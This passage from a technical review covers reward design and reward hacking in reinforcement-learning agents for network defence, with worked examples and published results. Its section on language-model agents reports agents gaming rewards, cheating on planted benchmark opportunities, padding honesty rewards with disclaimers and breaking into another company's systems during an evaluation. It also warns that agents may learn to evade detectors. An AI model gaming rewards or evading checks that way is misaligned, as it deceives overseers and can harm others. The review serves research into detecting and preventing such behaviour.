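The guarantee fails when agents can choose at random. Under the reward that counts only the first two servers, an agent that patches only the first server, and does so half the time, earns 0.5 on average. An agent that patches only the third server earns nothing, but its true value is 1, compared with 0.5 for the first agent. The reward is therefore hackable by the strict definition. Maximising it would still do fairly well, because training would move from both policies to one that patches the first two servers, which has a true value of at least 2. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

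Skalse and colleagues show that their impossibility result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum on the written reward.

The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The CAGE simulator roughly fits these assumptions, because its penalties depend on which machines the attacker holds and what both sides have just done. A penalty for flaws more than two weeks old fits only if the state includes each flaw's age. The theorem covers policies that respond to the full state, which a network defender can't see, so it doesn't settle whether a particular reward is hackable for a defender with a partial view.

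### Objectives left out of the sum

Leaving something out of the reward can do much more harm when the agent can earn more reward by using that thing up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that divides limited resources among several things a person values, while its reward counts only some of them.

For example, suppose an organisation values protection and business continuity equally, and that the two compete for the same staff time and maintenance windows. Let the possible combinations satisfy

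protection² + continuity² ≤ 100,

so that each extra point of protection uses up more continuity than the last. The reward counts only protection.

| Stage of training | Protection (the reward) | Continuity | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Later | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later still | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Highest reward | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

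Training improves the true total at first, so someone who saw only the early results would probably approve of the reward. By the end, the organisation is worse off than before it used the agent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can become arbitrarily bad for any fixed reward that leaves out at least one valued thing. The three main conditions are that the valued things compete for a shared resource, that extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, and that something the reward omits can fall far enough. The third condition is often the easiest to change. In the example, a separate rule keeping continuity at 8 or above would stop the agent at 6 points of protection and raise the true total from 10.0 to 14.0.

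Patching seems to meet the first two conditions quite well. Repairs compete with other work for staff time, and a sensible team fixes the most dangerous flaws first, so later repairs achieve less. However, the theorem also assumes the reward rises with every increase in the things it counts. The CAGE reward has a maximum of zero, so an agent that already keeps the attacker out gains nothing by sacrificing more. But an asset-value term that credits every repair keeps rewarding the agent for continuing.

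Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the reward regularly can prevent the damage. At each review, a person chooses what currently matters most, and the agent works on that until the next review. In the example, the reviewer would stop rewarding further protection at about 7.1. This is certain to help only if reviews are frequent compared with how fast the agent changes things, and if the agent gives up things the reward omits only when doing so gains something the reward includes. Without the second assumption, the agent could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

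### Stopping training early

If the true total rises and then falls, the designer could try to stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when this is possible. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so a reward function works like a direction in the space of policies. Two reward functions at an angle of 0° rank all policies identically. If the angle is less than 90°, moving the policy directly along one function's direction also increases its total reward under the other.

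Training follows the written reward until it reaches a limit, such as a defender being able to take only one action per step. It then has to move along that limit, and this new direction may lead away from the true objective. Each further limit changes the direction again. A reward can therefore help early in training and do harm later, even though neither the reward nor the objective has changed.

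Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial tasks such as grids and random networks of states. They generated pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make faulty rewards at different angles from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure doesn't estimate how often the same would happen with security agents, because designers don't choose rewards at random and the figure counts even very small falls.

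Their method for stopping early needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the written and true rewards. Training should stop when

gain in written reward / change in behaviour < sin θ × (steepest possible gain).

If the angle might be as large as 30°, training should stop once progress falls below half the steepest possible rate, because sin 30° = 0.5. If the angle is at most 10°, training could continue until progress fell to about 17% of that rate.

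This prevented every fall in the experiments, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with ordinary training.

Using the rule exactly on a realistic network would be very hard. The CAGE network has 1.6 million possible states and 145 actions, which makes about 230 million state-action pairs. The designer could estimate the frequencies by running the policy many times, but would still need evidence about the true reward to choose θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements as that evidence. They also found that short-sighted agents had less severe falls in true reward, but a short-sighted defender would neglect slow attacks.

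### Staying close to current practice

Instead of stopping early, a designer can penalise the agent for behaving too differently from a policy that already works reasonably well. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show in *Correlated Proxies* how much difference is safe. They use the correlation r between the written and true rewards at each step under this reference policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (written gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

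Both gains are changes in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The number χ² measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed.

For example, suppose a security team restores a machine in 1% of steps, an agent does so in 10%, and everything else stays in proportion. Then χ² is 0.82. With r = 0.9, the written reward must rise by more than 0.39 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. If the agent instead restores machines in half of all steps, χ² is 24.3 and the written reward must rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations. The same reward is therefore much less reliable for an agent that behaves very differently from the team.

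Judging an agent against a reference policy is a less strict test than the earlier definition of hackability, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes. A reward can therefore misrank many policies and still pass this test.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea partly on the traffic, epidemic and insulin problems. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

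| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the faulty reward alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| With a penalty for choosing different actions | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 |
| With a penalty for a different mix of situations and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Penalising different actions didn't help in two of the three problems, because small differences can add up. An agent that gives slightly too little insulin each time can eventually put the patient in danger. Similarly, suppose 100 flaws arrive each week and an agent fixes 95, while the team would have fixed them all. The agent's weekly choices look almost the same as the team's, but after a year 260 more flaws are open.

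The results in the table are somewhat optimistic, since they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength with less information.

Security records only partly meet the assumptions. The guarantee doesn't apply if the agent does anything that the reference policy never does in the same situation, such as disconnecting a server that the team always leaves running. Estimating r also requires a measure of the true objective. If the records contain no major breach, they can't show how well the reward handles one. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) finds that work on detecting and repairing software flaws often lacks reliable tests that run the code, and that detection rewards rely on labels instead. A reward can match those labels closely without matching the harm that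 attackers cause.

### Reward hacking in language-model agents

Language-model agents provide newer evidence, although most studies measure how the finished agent behaves, not what happens as training on a known flaw continues. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is an exception, and adapts a set of simple grid games. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, but its reward also rises when it stands in a spot that makes all the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of this reward but only 3.4 points on the hidden score for real watering.

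Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on faulty rewards in several of the games. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. Larger models and more exploration didn't solve the problem. The researchers think the models were good enough from the start to find a high-reward strategy quickly, and then stopped searching for a safer one.

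Some of the failures in the untrained tests may have occurred because the prompts didn't explain the goal. In a boat-racing game, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A model that reasons at length scored 48.4 without that instruction. A network-defence agent trained from scratch also gets no instructions in words, so leaving out the explanation is fairly realistic for that kind of agent.

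Reinforcement learning may also make language models more likely to exploit flaws in ordinary office and programming tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step work with files and programs, where both shortcuts and honest solutions were available. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning after its initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but afterwards learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%.

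The difference is large, but the two models' later training differed in more than one way. The samples were also small. Each model had 40 single tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, 180 tasks in all, and the two rates are consistent with 1 and 25 exploits out of 180. Removing some of the opportunities for exploits cut them by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks. Some models with exploit rates near zero exploited more on harder versions of the tasks, so a low rate on easy tasks can be misleading.

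*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in nine agents that were current in September 2026. Its tasks are difficult and include a planted opportunity to cheat, and an attempt to cheat counts even if it fails. The table shows the percentages for five of the nine agents. The overall figure averages ten categories, one of which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

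| Agent | Overall | Client documents | Board games | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

These figures and those in Thaman's study come from different tasks and use different definitions of an exploit, so they don't show that reward hacking has since increased several times over. On matched tasks, however, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities than three newer agents, and used fewer of those they found. This fits the pattern of more capable agents exploiting more flaws. But Claude Opus 5.5 is also recent and had the lowest overall rate, so capability alone doesn't determine the result.

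Cheating also depended heavily on the surrounding software. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its maker's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Asking agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and one agent cheated more after being asked. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current ways of measuring reward hacking as underdeveloped, since many rely on another language model to inspect the agent's reasoning afterwards.

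Thaman reports that METR, an outside evaluation group, found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to raise an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. They also cite OpenAI's account of an incident in which reward gaming contributed to agents breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation.

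### Judging a flaw in a network-defence reward

A small network-defence agent can't cheat in most of the ways a language model can, because it starts with no knowledge of files or tests and can take only the actions the simulator provides. The percentages from language models are therefore a poor guide to how often such an agent would exploit a flaw. They are much more relevant if an organisation gives the same job to a language model that can run commands and edit the records behind the reward.

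A rough calculation can show how easily the small agent could find a flaw. Suppose it is untrained and chooses at random among the 145 actions in CAGE Challenge 2, in episodes of 100 steps.

| What the exploit requires | How often random play finds it |
|---|---|
| One particular action | In about half of all episodes |
| Two particular actions in a row | About once in 210 episodes |
| Three particular actions in a row | About once in 31,000 episodes |

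An agent will learn an exploit much sooner if each step towards it also earns some reward. Making one small repair per week to the same valuable server is an exploit of this kind because each repair earns reward immediately. A simulator bug that requires an exact sequence of actions may do no harm for most of the training and then change the agent's behaviour abruptly.

The designer also has to consider how well the agent has learned. Agents that miss a simple, higher-reward defence, as those trained on dense rewards did in Yawning Titan, may miss many exploits too. A reward flaw that looks harmless in these agents could become serious if someone corrects the training settings, enlarges the network or trains for longer.

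It is therefore worth training at least one agent with more resources than the planned one, such as a larger neural network and several times as many training steps. If the reward keeps rising while an independent measure of security gets worse, the flaw matters. If both keep improving, the designer has some evidence that the planned agent will be safe from that flaw, but only for the attackers, actions and computer network tested. Security can worsen suddenly as agents get larger, so a smooth trend across smaller agents isn't enough to predict what a larger one will do.

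A flaw with severe consequences is worth fixing even if the agent is unlikely to find it. If a three-action sequence would shut down a hospital's patient records, the designer shouldn't rely on that sequence being rare, because a training run of several million steps would probably include it at least once. A flaw that makes the agent restore a few extra test machines can wait, as long as someone rechecks it after each change to the agent.

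## Testing the trained policy against something other than its reward

Researchers usually report a trained agent's average reward, but that number can't reveal a faulty reward formula. In the weekly example with wK = 1, an agent gets the highest possible total reward by leaving the database server open to attack. Hicks and colleagues warn that average reward measures only how well an agent has optimised the formula it was trained on.

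McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 17 modelled the security task incorrectly and another six had minor errors, mostly in how they represented the network and its changes. One of their examples is a defence policy that locks every account.

A useful test therefore needs something the reward doesn't contain, such as a separate count of compromised machines (as in the comparison of five rewards), an expert's judgement, or an attacker the agent hasn't encountered.

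### Ranking hand-written policies before training

The easiest test doesn't require a trained agent. The designer writes down a few simple policies, calculates the reward each would receive, and checks whether ranking them by reward matches the security team's ranking.

For example, suppose the weekly case runs for four weeks with six staff hours a week, wA = 1, wC = 0.5 and wK = 3. The database server (value 10) has a critical flaw from the start. In week 2, a critical flaw appears on an isolated printer (value 1), and a flaw scoring 8.8 appears on the mail gateway (value 8). Each of these three flaws takes six hours to fix. Attackers are exploiting the database and gateway flaws but not the printer's. Six minor flaws also appear every week on new test machines (value 2 each), and each flaw takes one hour to fix.

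The team compares five policies:

- The expert plan fixes the database server, then the gateway, the printer and six minor flaws.
- Severity first does the same work but fixes the printer before the gateway.
- Quick repairs fixes only minor flaws.
- Do nothing leaves every flaw open.
- Switch off shuts down every machine with a flaw, which takes half an hour each and counts as a fix. It corresponds to restoring everything in network defence.

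| Policy | Experts' rank | Original reward | With a downtime penalty | With K changed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert plan | 1 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Severity first | 2 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Quick repairs | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 4 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Switch off | 5 | 60.25 | −44.75 | −44.75 |

The original reward ranks switching everything off far above the other policies, and no value of wK can change that, because this policy never leaves a critical flaw open. The fourth column subtracts 15 points for each week that the database server or the gateway is off. The severity-first policy still scores higher than the expert plan there, because the gateway's flaw falls just below the cut-off for K. In the last column, K counts flaws under active attack instead of critical ones, and the ranking matches the experts'.

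The test took a few sums and revealed two faults that changing the weights would not have fixed. The final ranking is fragile, since the severity-first policy beats the quick-repairs policy by only one point. The test can also compare only policies that somebody has thought of. None of these five makes one small repair a week to the same valuable server, so the test would not reveal the incentive to do that.

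In CAGE Challenge 2, the baseline policies might be doing nothing, restoring a machine at every step, restoring only machines with alerts, and following an expert's response plan. Restoring a machine at every step loses at least 100 points over 100 steps. Agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the competition's reward lost about 99 on average, so it would be useful to measure how much better they did than this crude rule.

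Other researchers can repeat the test only if they know the whole reward function. McFadden and colleagues found that ten of the 66 papers left theirs partly unclear.

### Measuring agreement with experts

With more than a handful of policies, a single score for agreement is useful. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the measure behind the spacecraft-landing study described earlier. Its full form allows for ties:

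score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The five patching policies make ten pairs. The original reward ranks five pairs in the same order as the experts and five in the opposite order, so it scores 0. The downtime penalty raises the score to (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, and the change to K raises it to 1. If the experts considered doing nothing and switching everything off equally bad, the original reward would score (5 − 4) / √(9 × 10) = 0.11.

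The score depends heavily on which behaviours are compared. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A person would rank them in the same order, so the reward would score a perfect 1. They then add a driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. This driver earns 4 on average, more than the parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. One of the six pairs is then reversed, and the score falls to 0.67. A security team should likewise include risky policies, such as installing every patch at once with a one-in-ten chance of an outage.

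Muslimani and colleagues tested the agreement score on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs of the hungry-and-thirsty grid task, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions for it. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They picked it 93% of the time when they also saw the agreement score, and 95% of the time when they saw both the score and a chart of the rankings.

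The study made the expert's job unusually easy by generating the "expert" ranking from the task's true score, so the ranking contained no mistakes or disagreements. Participants took about half as long with the score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't include the time a real expert would need to rank the runs. In this small grid, scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. A network defence can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 incidents probably wouldn't be enough.

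Software can also fit the weights to an expert's preferences automatically. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) trained rewards to maximise a smoothed version of the score, and these rewards matched or beat a standard method in three simulated control tasks. A designer who does this should hold back some of the expert's comparisons for testing, because agreement on the pairs used for fitting is not an independent test.

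### Counting what the agent does

After training, the designer can count the agent's actions by type of machine and record the machine's condition before and after each action. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* for Cardiffuni and Mindrake, which came first and third in CAGE Challenge 2. They ran each agent 1,000 times in each of nine settings, combining three attackers (one of which does nothing) with three episode lengths. They recorded the true condition of 12 machines before every defensive action. Their results broadly agreed with the official ones, though they couldn't reproduce the exact scores.

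Both agents usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps of a break-in. But 65% to 70% of their restores were on machines where the attacker had only ordinary access rights. Ending the intruder's processes would have worked just as well there, and carries no penalty.

The first-placed agent, Cardiffuni, also relied heavily on an action that almost never did anything. When the attacker was active, about 56% of its actions were removals, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals on a machine where the attacker had ordinary access, so only about one removal in 215 could remove an intruder.

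When either action would clean the machine, the reward correctly scores removing the intruder 1 point higher than restoring, so the unnecessary restores don't show that the reward is wrong. The agents may have learned badly, or they may have been cautious because they couldn't tell how much access the attacker had.

A rough calculation helps to choose between these explanations. Suppose the attacker had full control in the other 30% to 35% of cases, the machine is a server, and the agent can't tell the cases apart. An agent that tries a removal first loses nothing if the removal works. If it fails, the agent loses 1 point for the extra step of intrusion and 1 for the restore that follows. Its average loss is therefore 0.6 to 0.7 points, compared with 1 for restoring straight away.

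Restoring at once would be better only if a failed removal also raised the chance of one disruption by about 9 to 13 percentage points. That seems high for a single step's delay, so poor learning probably explains at least some of the restores. The designer could check by saving the simulator's state before each restore and rerunning it with a removal instead. If the total reward rises on average, the agent missed a better option. Training another agent that can see the attacker's true level of access would show how many of the remaining restores are due to caution.

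The removals point to a flaw in the reward. Most of Cardiffuni's removals came when there was no break-in to respond to, and the reward scores a pointless removal the same as waiting. This is harmless in the simulator, but on a real network the agent might keep ending legitimate programs. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty for such actions should depend on how many users they affect. CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition, includes simulated users who can trigger false alarms, and it penalises defences that stop these users from working.

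Cardiffuni still narrowly beat Mindrake in all six settings with an active attacker, because the competition ranked agents by the same reward that ignores useless removals. Counts of useless removals should cover several training runs, since agents trained on the same reward can behave differently.

### Attackers who respond

Many tests replay past attacks or use an attacker with a fixed script. The attacks don't change when the defence improves, so these tests can rank a worse defensive rule above a better one. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 recorded attacks came through its remote-access server and 10 through its mail server. One patching rule blocks every attack on the remote-access server but none on the mail server. Another divides staff time between the two and blocks 80% of attacks on each. The first rule does better on the recorded attacks, blocking 90 to the second's 80, but it would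 block none from an attacker who switched to the mail server, while the second would still block 80%.

| Patching rule | Stopped in a replay | Stopped if attackers try both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access server only | 90 | 0 |
| Both servers | 80 | 64 |

The first rule scores better in the replay, although it doesn't stop any attacker who is willing to try the other server. The figure of 64 assumes that success on the two routes is independent, so 0.8 × 0.8 of the attackers fail at both. The numbers are invented, but the reversal requires only a second route and an attacker who looks for it.

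A defence that does well against the scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 has faced particularly unresponsive opponents that waste much of their time. Claypoole and colleagues found that these attackers tend to repeat a failed attack on the same service, and that 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain full control were on machines they already controlled.

Jiang and colleagues built both kinds of attacker into CyGATE. One follows a five-stage script based on a hacking group called APT3. The other estimates which flaws the defender has patched, updates that estimate after each success or failure, and temporarily drops tactics that keep failing. They compared four fixed patching rules with a learning agent that chooses how to weight severity, predicted exploitation, asset value and cost. They ran each one 100 times with a patching budget of $7,500. The last column shows the value protected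 minus the cost of patching.

| Patching rule | Runs with no machine compromised | Value protected | Patching cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7% | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| Severity and predicted exploitation | 6% | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Business value | 11% | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Risk divided by cost | 7% | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
| Learning agent | 21% | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

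These results combine the attackers, so they don't show how often a fixed script would misrank the rules. They do show that the ranking depends on the measure. The learning agent prevented every compromise in nearly twice as many runs as the business-value rule, but it also spent nearly twice as much. On net value, one of the measures Jiang and colleagues chose, the business-value rule is $261 ahead. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the result hardly supports replacing the rule with a trained agent on grounds of cost.

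The agent's reward may have encouraged the spending. The example weights in the paper give 30% to preserved value, 25% to return on patching costs, 25% to the number of patches applied and 20% to a penalty for open critical flaws. A quarter of the weight therefore rewards patching whether or not it stops an attack. The term for return on costs discourages such spending, and only retraining without the patch count would show which of the two terms had more influence.

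*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that stopping a past attack isn't enough. It describes contests in which one AI agent changed a program's source code to fix a flaw and another tried to break in again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent trials. Writing a repair is also a different task from deciding which existing patch to install first.

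For a network-defence agent, the equivalent test is to freeze the trained policy and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does much more damage than the scripted ones, the defence has a weakness that the earlier tests missed. If it does not, the defence may be sound or the attacker may have learned badly, so the designer should try several attackers with different training settings.

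### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They ran the policy under test in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities it gave each action with those a trusted policy would give in the same situation. The trusted policy was one that people had judged acceptable, though not the best possible. If the difference was large, the detector flagged the policy under test.

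Three detectors were tested on 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic simulators, 38 of them problematic. Two detectors averaged the differences over a run, each with its own distance formula, and the third took the gap between the smallest and largest difference. The table shows how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

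| Simulator and flaw in the reward | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging road, too narrow a scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging road, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

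Every detector fell below 60% on at least one problem, and the best one for the epidemic was the worst for the bottleneck, so a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, or 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost five percentage points.

These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not how harmful it is. A patching agent that correctly moved the mail gateway up the list would trigger the detector if the trusted policy ranked flaws by severity score. An agent that skipped a few flaws each week might not trigger it, even as the backlog grew. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding situations a person should review than for approving a policy. Pan and colleagues also warn against training an agent to avoid triggering the detector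 unless the detector can withstand such training, because the agent may learn to evade it.

### From realistic networks to live ones

After simulation, agents are usually tested on a cyber range, an isolated network of virtual machines running real software. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested trained agents on one with 37 machines. An automated attacker worked for two hours while simulated users did ordinary office tasks. The defending agent could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and its score combined the harm from the attack with the disruption from its own actions.

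A hand-written rule that acted on every alert was good at stopping the attacker but caused a lot of disruption. One of the trained agents consistently achieved a lower combined cost than this rule and kept the attacker from completing its plan. Five people experienced in reading security logs did the same job at the lowest cost. They also handled false alarms better than every automated defender. This weakness in the automated defenders would not show up in CAGE Challenge 2, which has no ordinary users to cause false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach still needs significant work before it is practical.

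A British defence research programme moved an agent from a simulator to a test system with real hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay a report that the move had some success after considerable engineering work.

Published research appears to contain no account of a reward-trained defence agent failing on a live network, though news reports or company records might. The lack of published failures is weak evidence of safety, because few such agents seem to have run on live networks and a company whose agent caused an outage would have little reason to publish the details.

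An organisation that wants to go further could begin with a trial in which the agent only recommends. The agent receives live data and proposes actions, but staff keep making the decisions. They should record what they intend to do before they see the recommendation, because otherwise they may start to agree with it out of habit. Several signs would suggest a faulty reward:

- The agent keeps proposing the same action on quiet days, as Cardiffuni did with removals.
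- Staff reject recommendations mostly for one kind of machine or one kind of action, which may mean that the reward leaves out a cost they know about.
- The recommendations change sharply when a scanner fails or a severity score moves by a tenth of a point.
- The reward calculated from live records improves while intrusions, help desk calls and reversed patches don't.

The length of the trial limits what it can show. If staff review 300 recommendations and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 recommendations a day would propose something harmful every other day on average. An organisation that averages two serious intrusions a year has about a 61% chance of seeing none in a three-month trial, so it would need to stage some attacks.

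Staff also look after the network throughout the trial. If the agent would let a backlog build up or leave an intruder in place, they will usually deal with the problem before the consequences appear. The trial can be used to test whether individual recommendations are sensible, but finding out what happens after the agent has been in charge for a month requires a simulator or a cyber range.

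## When to replace the single sum with limits, several policies or human approval

A weighted sum suits staff hours and minor flaws, which most organisations are willing to trade against each other. It works less well for a legal duty or a hospital's patient records, where no saving would justify falling below a certain level. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed weights suit preferences, but that a requirement with a meaningful threshold should be imposed as a limit during training.

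### Limits

To use limits, the designer picks one quantity to maximise and states how much of each other quantity is acceptable:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every limit k.

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_k(π) is its expected cost of type k, and d_k is the most of that cost the organisation will accept. For example, a patching agent could minimise staff hours while leaving no critical flaw open for more than 14 days. J_k(π) would be the expected number of critical flaws open longer than that.

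The usual way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply to characters in video games. It combines everything into one formula:

L = J_R − Σ λ_k(J_k − d_k).

Each λ_k is a weight, zero or positive, that changes during training. The software improves the policy for a while using the current weights, then updates each weight:

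new λ_k = max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k)).

The step size η sets how fast the weights move. A weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same formula and alternating updates, so the method is still in standard use.

For example, suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 overdue flaws per week, the reward is measured in staff hours, and η is 10. If the agent averages 0.6, the weight rises by 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5, so each overdue flaw lowers the reward by five staff hours more than before. If the average later drops to 0.05, the weight falls by 0.5. A limit of zero is awkward because the number of overdue flaws can't be negative, so the weight could never fall.

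At any moment, the agent is training on an ordinary weighted sum, R − Σ λ_k C_k, where C_k is the cost at each step. If η were 0, the weights would never change, and the method would be the same as using fixed penalties. Otherwise, the designer sets the limits and the software searches for the weights. If the weight settles at 30, loosening the limit slightly would save about 30 hours of staff time per extra overdue flaw.

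A manager can judge a 14-day deadline much more easily than a value of wK. Ramirez and colleagues add that loosening a deadline is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can look like routine tuning.

Roy and colleagues show how hard it can be to find fixed weights by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements, and they tried seven weights for each. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90% of the time, every weight met it and many also gave good performance. When the agent also had to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, only two of the 49 combinations worked. With a third requirement, about energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer search might have found one, but each attempt took three million training steps.

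Ramirez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of that target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search could find a suitable weight.

### Limits that are impossible, or too easy to meet

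If seven critical flaws arrive each week and the team can fix only five, no policy can keep them all under 14 days. The penalty weight on that limit then rises at every update until the rest of the reward hardly counts. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by forbidding an agent to touch the ground. The weight kept growing, and training eventually collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on the limits and the main reward to always add up to 1, although the agent still could not meet the limit.

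A weight that never stops growing is therefore a useful warning, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. The organisation can respond by adding staff, extending the deadline or narrowing the rule, for example to flaws that have a patch. An agent trained on fixed weights would leave some flaws open without anyone having to make that decision.

An agent can also meet every limit yet neglect its job. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the agent obeyed them all but stopped trying to reach the goal. They fixed this by also requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

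Something similar seems to have happened in network defence. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained agents in the CAGE Challenge 4 simulator, where five agents defend a network for 500 steps. Silva allowed them at most 50 restores per episode, ten restores without a visible alert, and 20 changes to firewall rules. The table compares two versions of the same type of agent against two policies that need no training.

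| Defender | Average reward | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without limits | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| Trained with limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |

Silva argues that the loss of reward is necessary because no organisation could deploy an agent that restores machines hundreds of times. That is a fair objection to the agents trained without limits. But although the limits stopped the excessive restores, the agents trained with them scored slightly worse than doing nothing, which also meets the restore limit. Two longer runs gave almost the same score (−6,962).

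The paper also reports no "catastrophic" episodes for these agents, which it defines by the average level of alerts. Taking no action also produced none, so this result isn't evidence that the limits prevented serious attacks. A better test would add a limit on the harm itself, such as the number of disruptions, much as Roy and colleagues required their agent to reach its goal.

The results don't isolate the effect of the Lagrangian method, because the software also blocked restores once the agents had used up their budget. A more elaborate agent in the same study averaged 48.2 restores, just within the limit, but exceeded it in 13.8% of episodes. The method controls the average number of restores, so a designer who cares about every episode should limit the share of episodes that go over.

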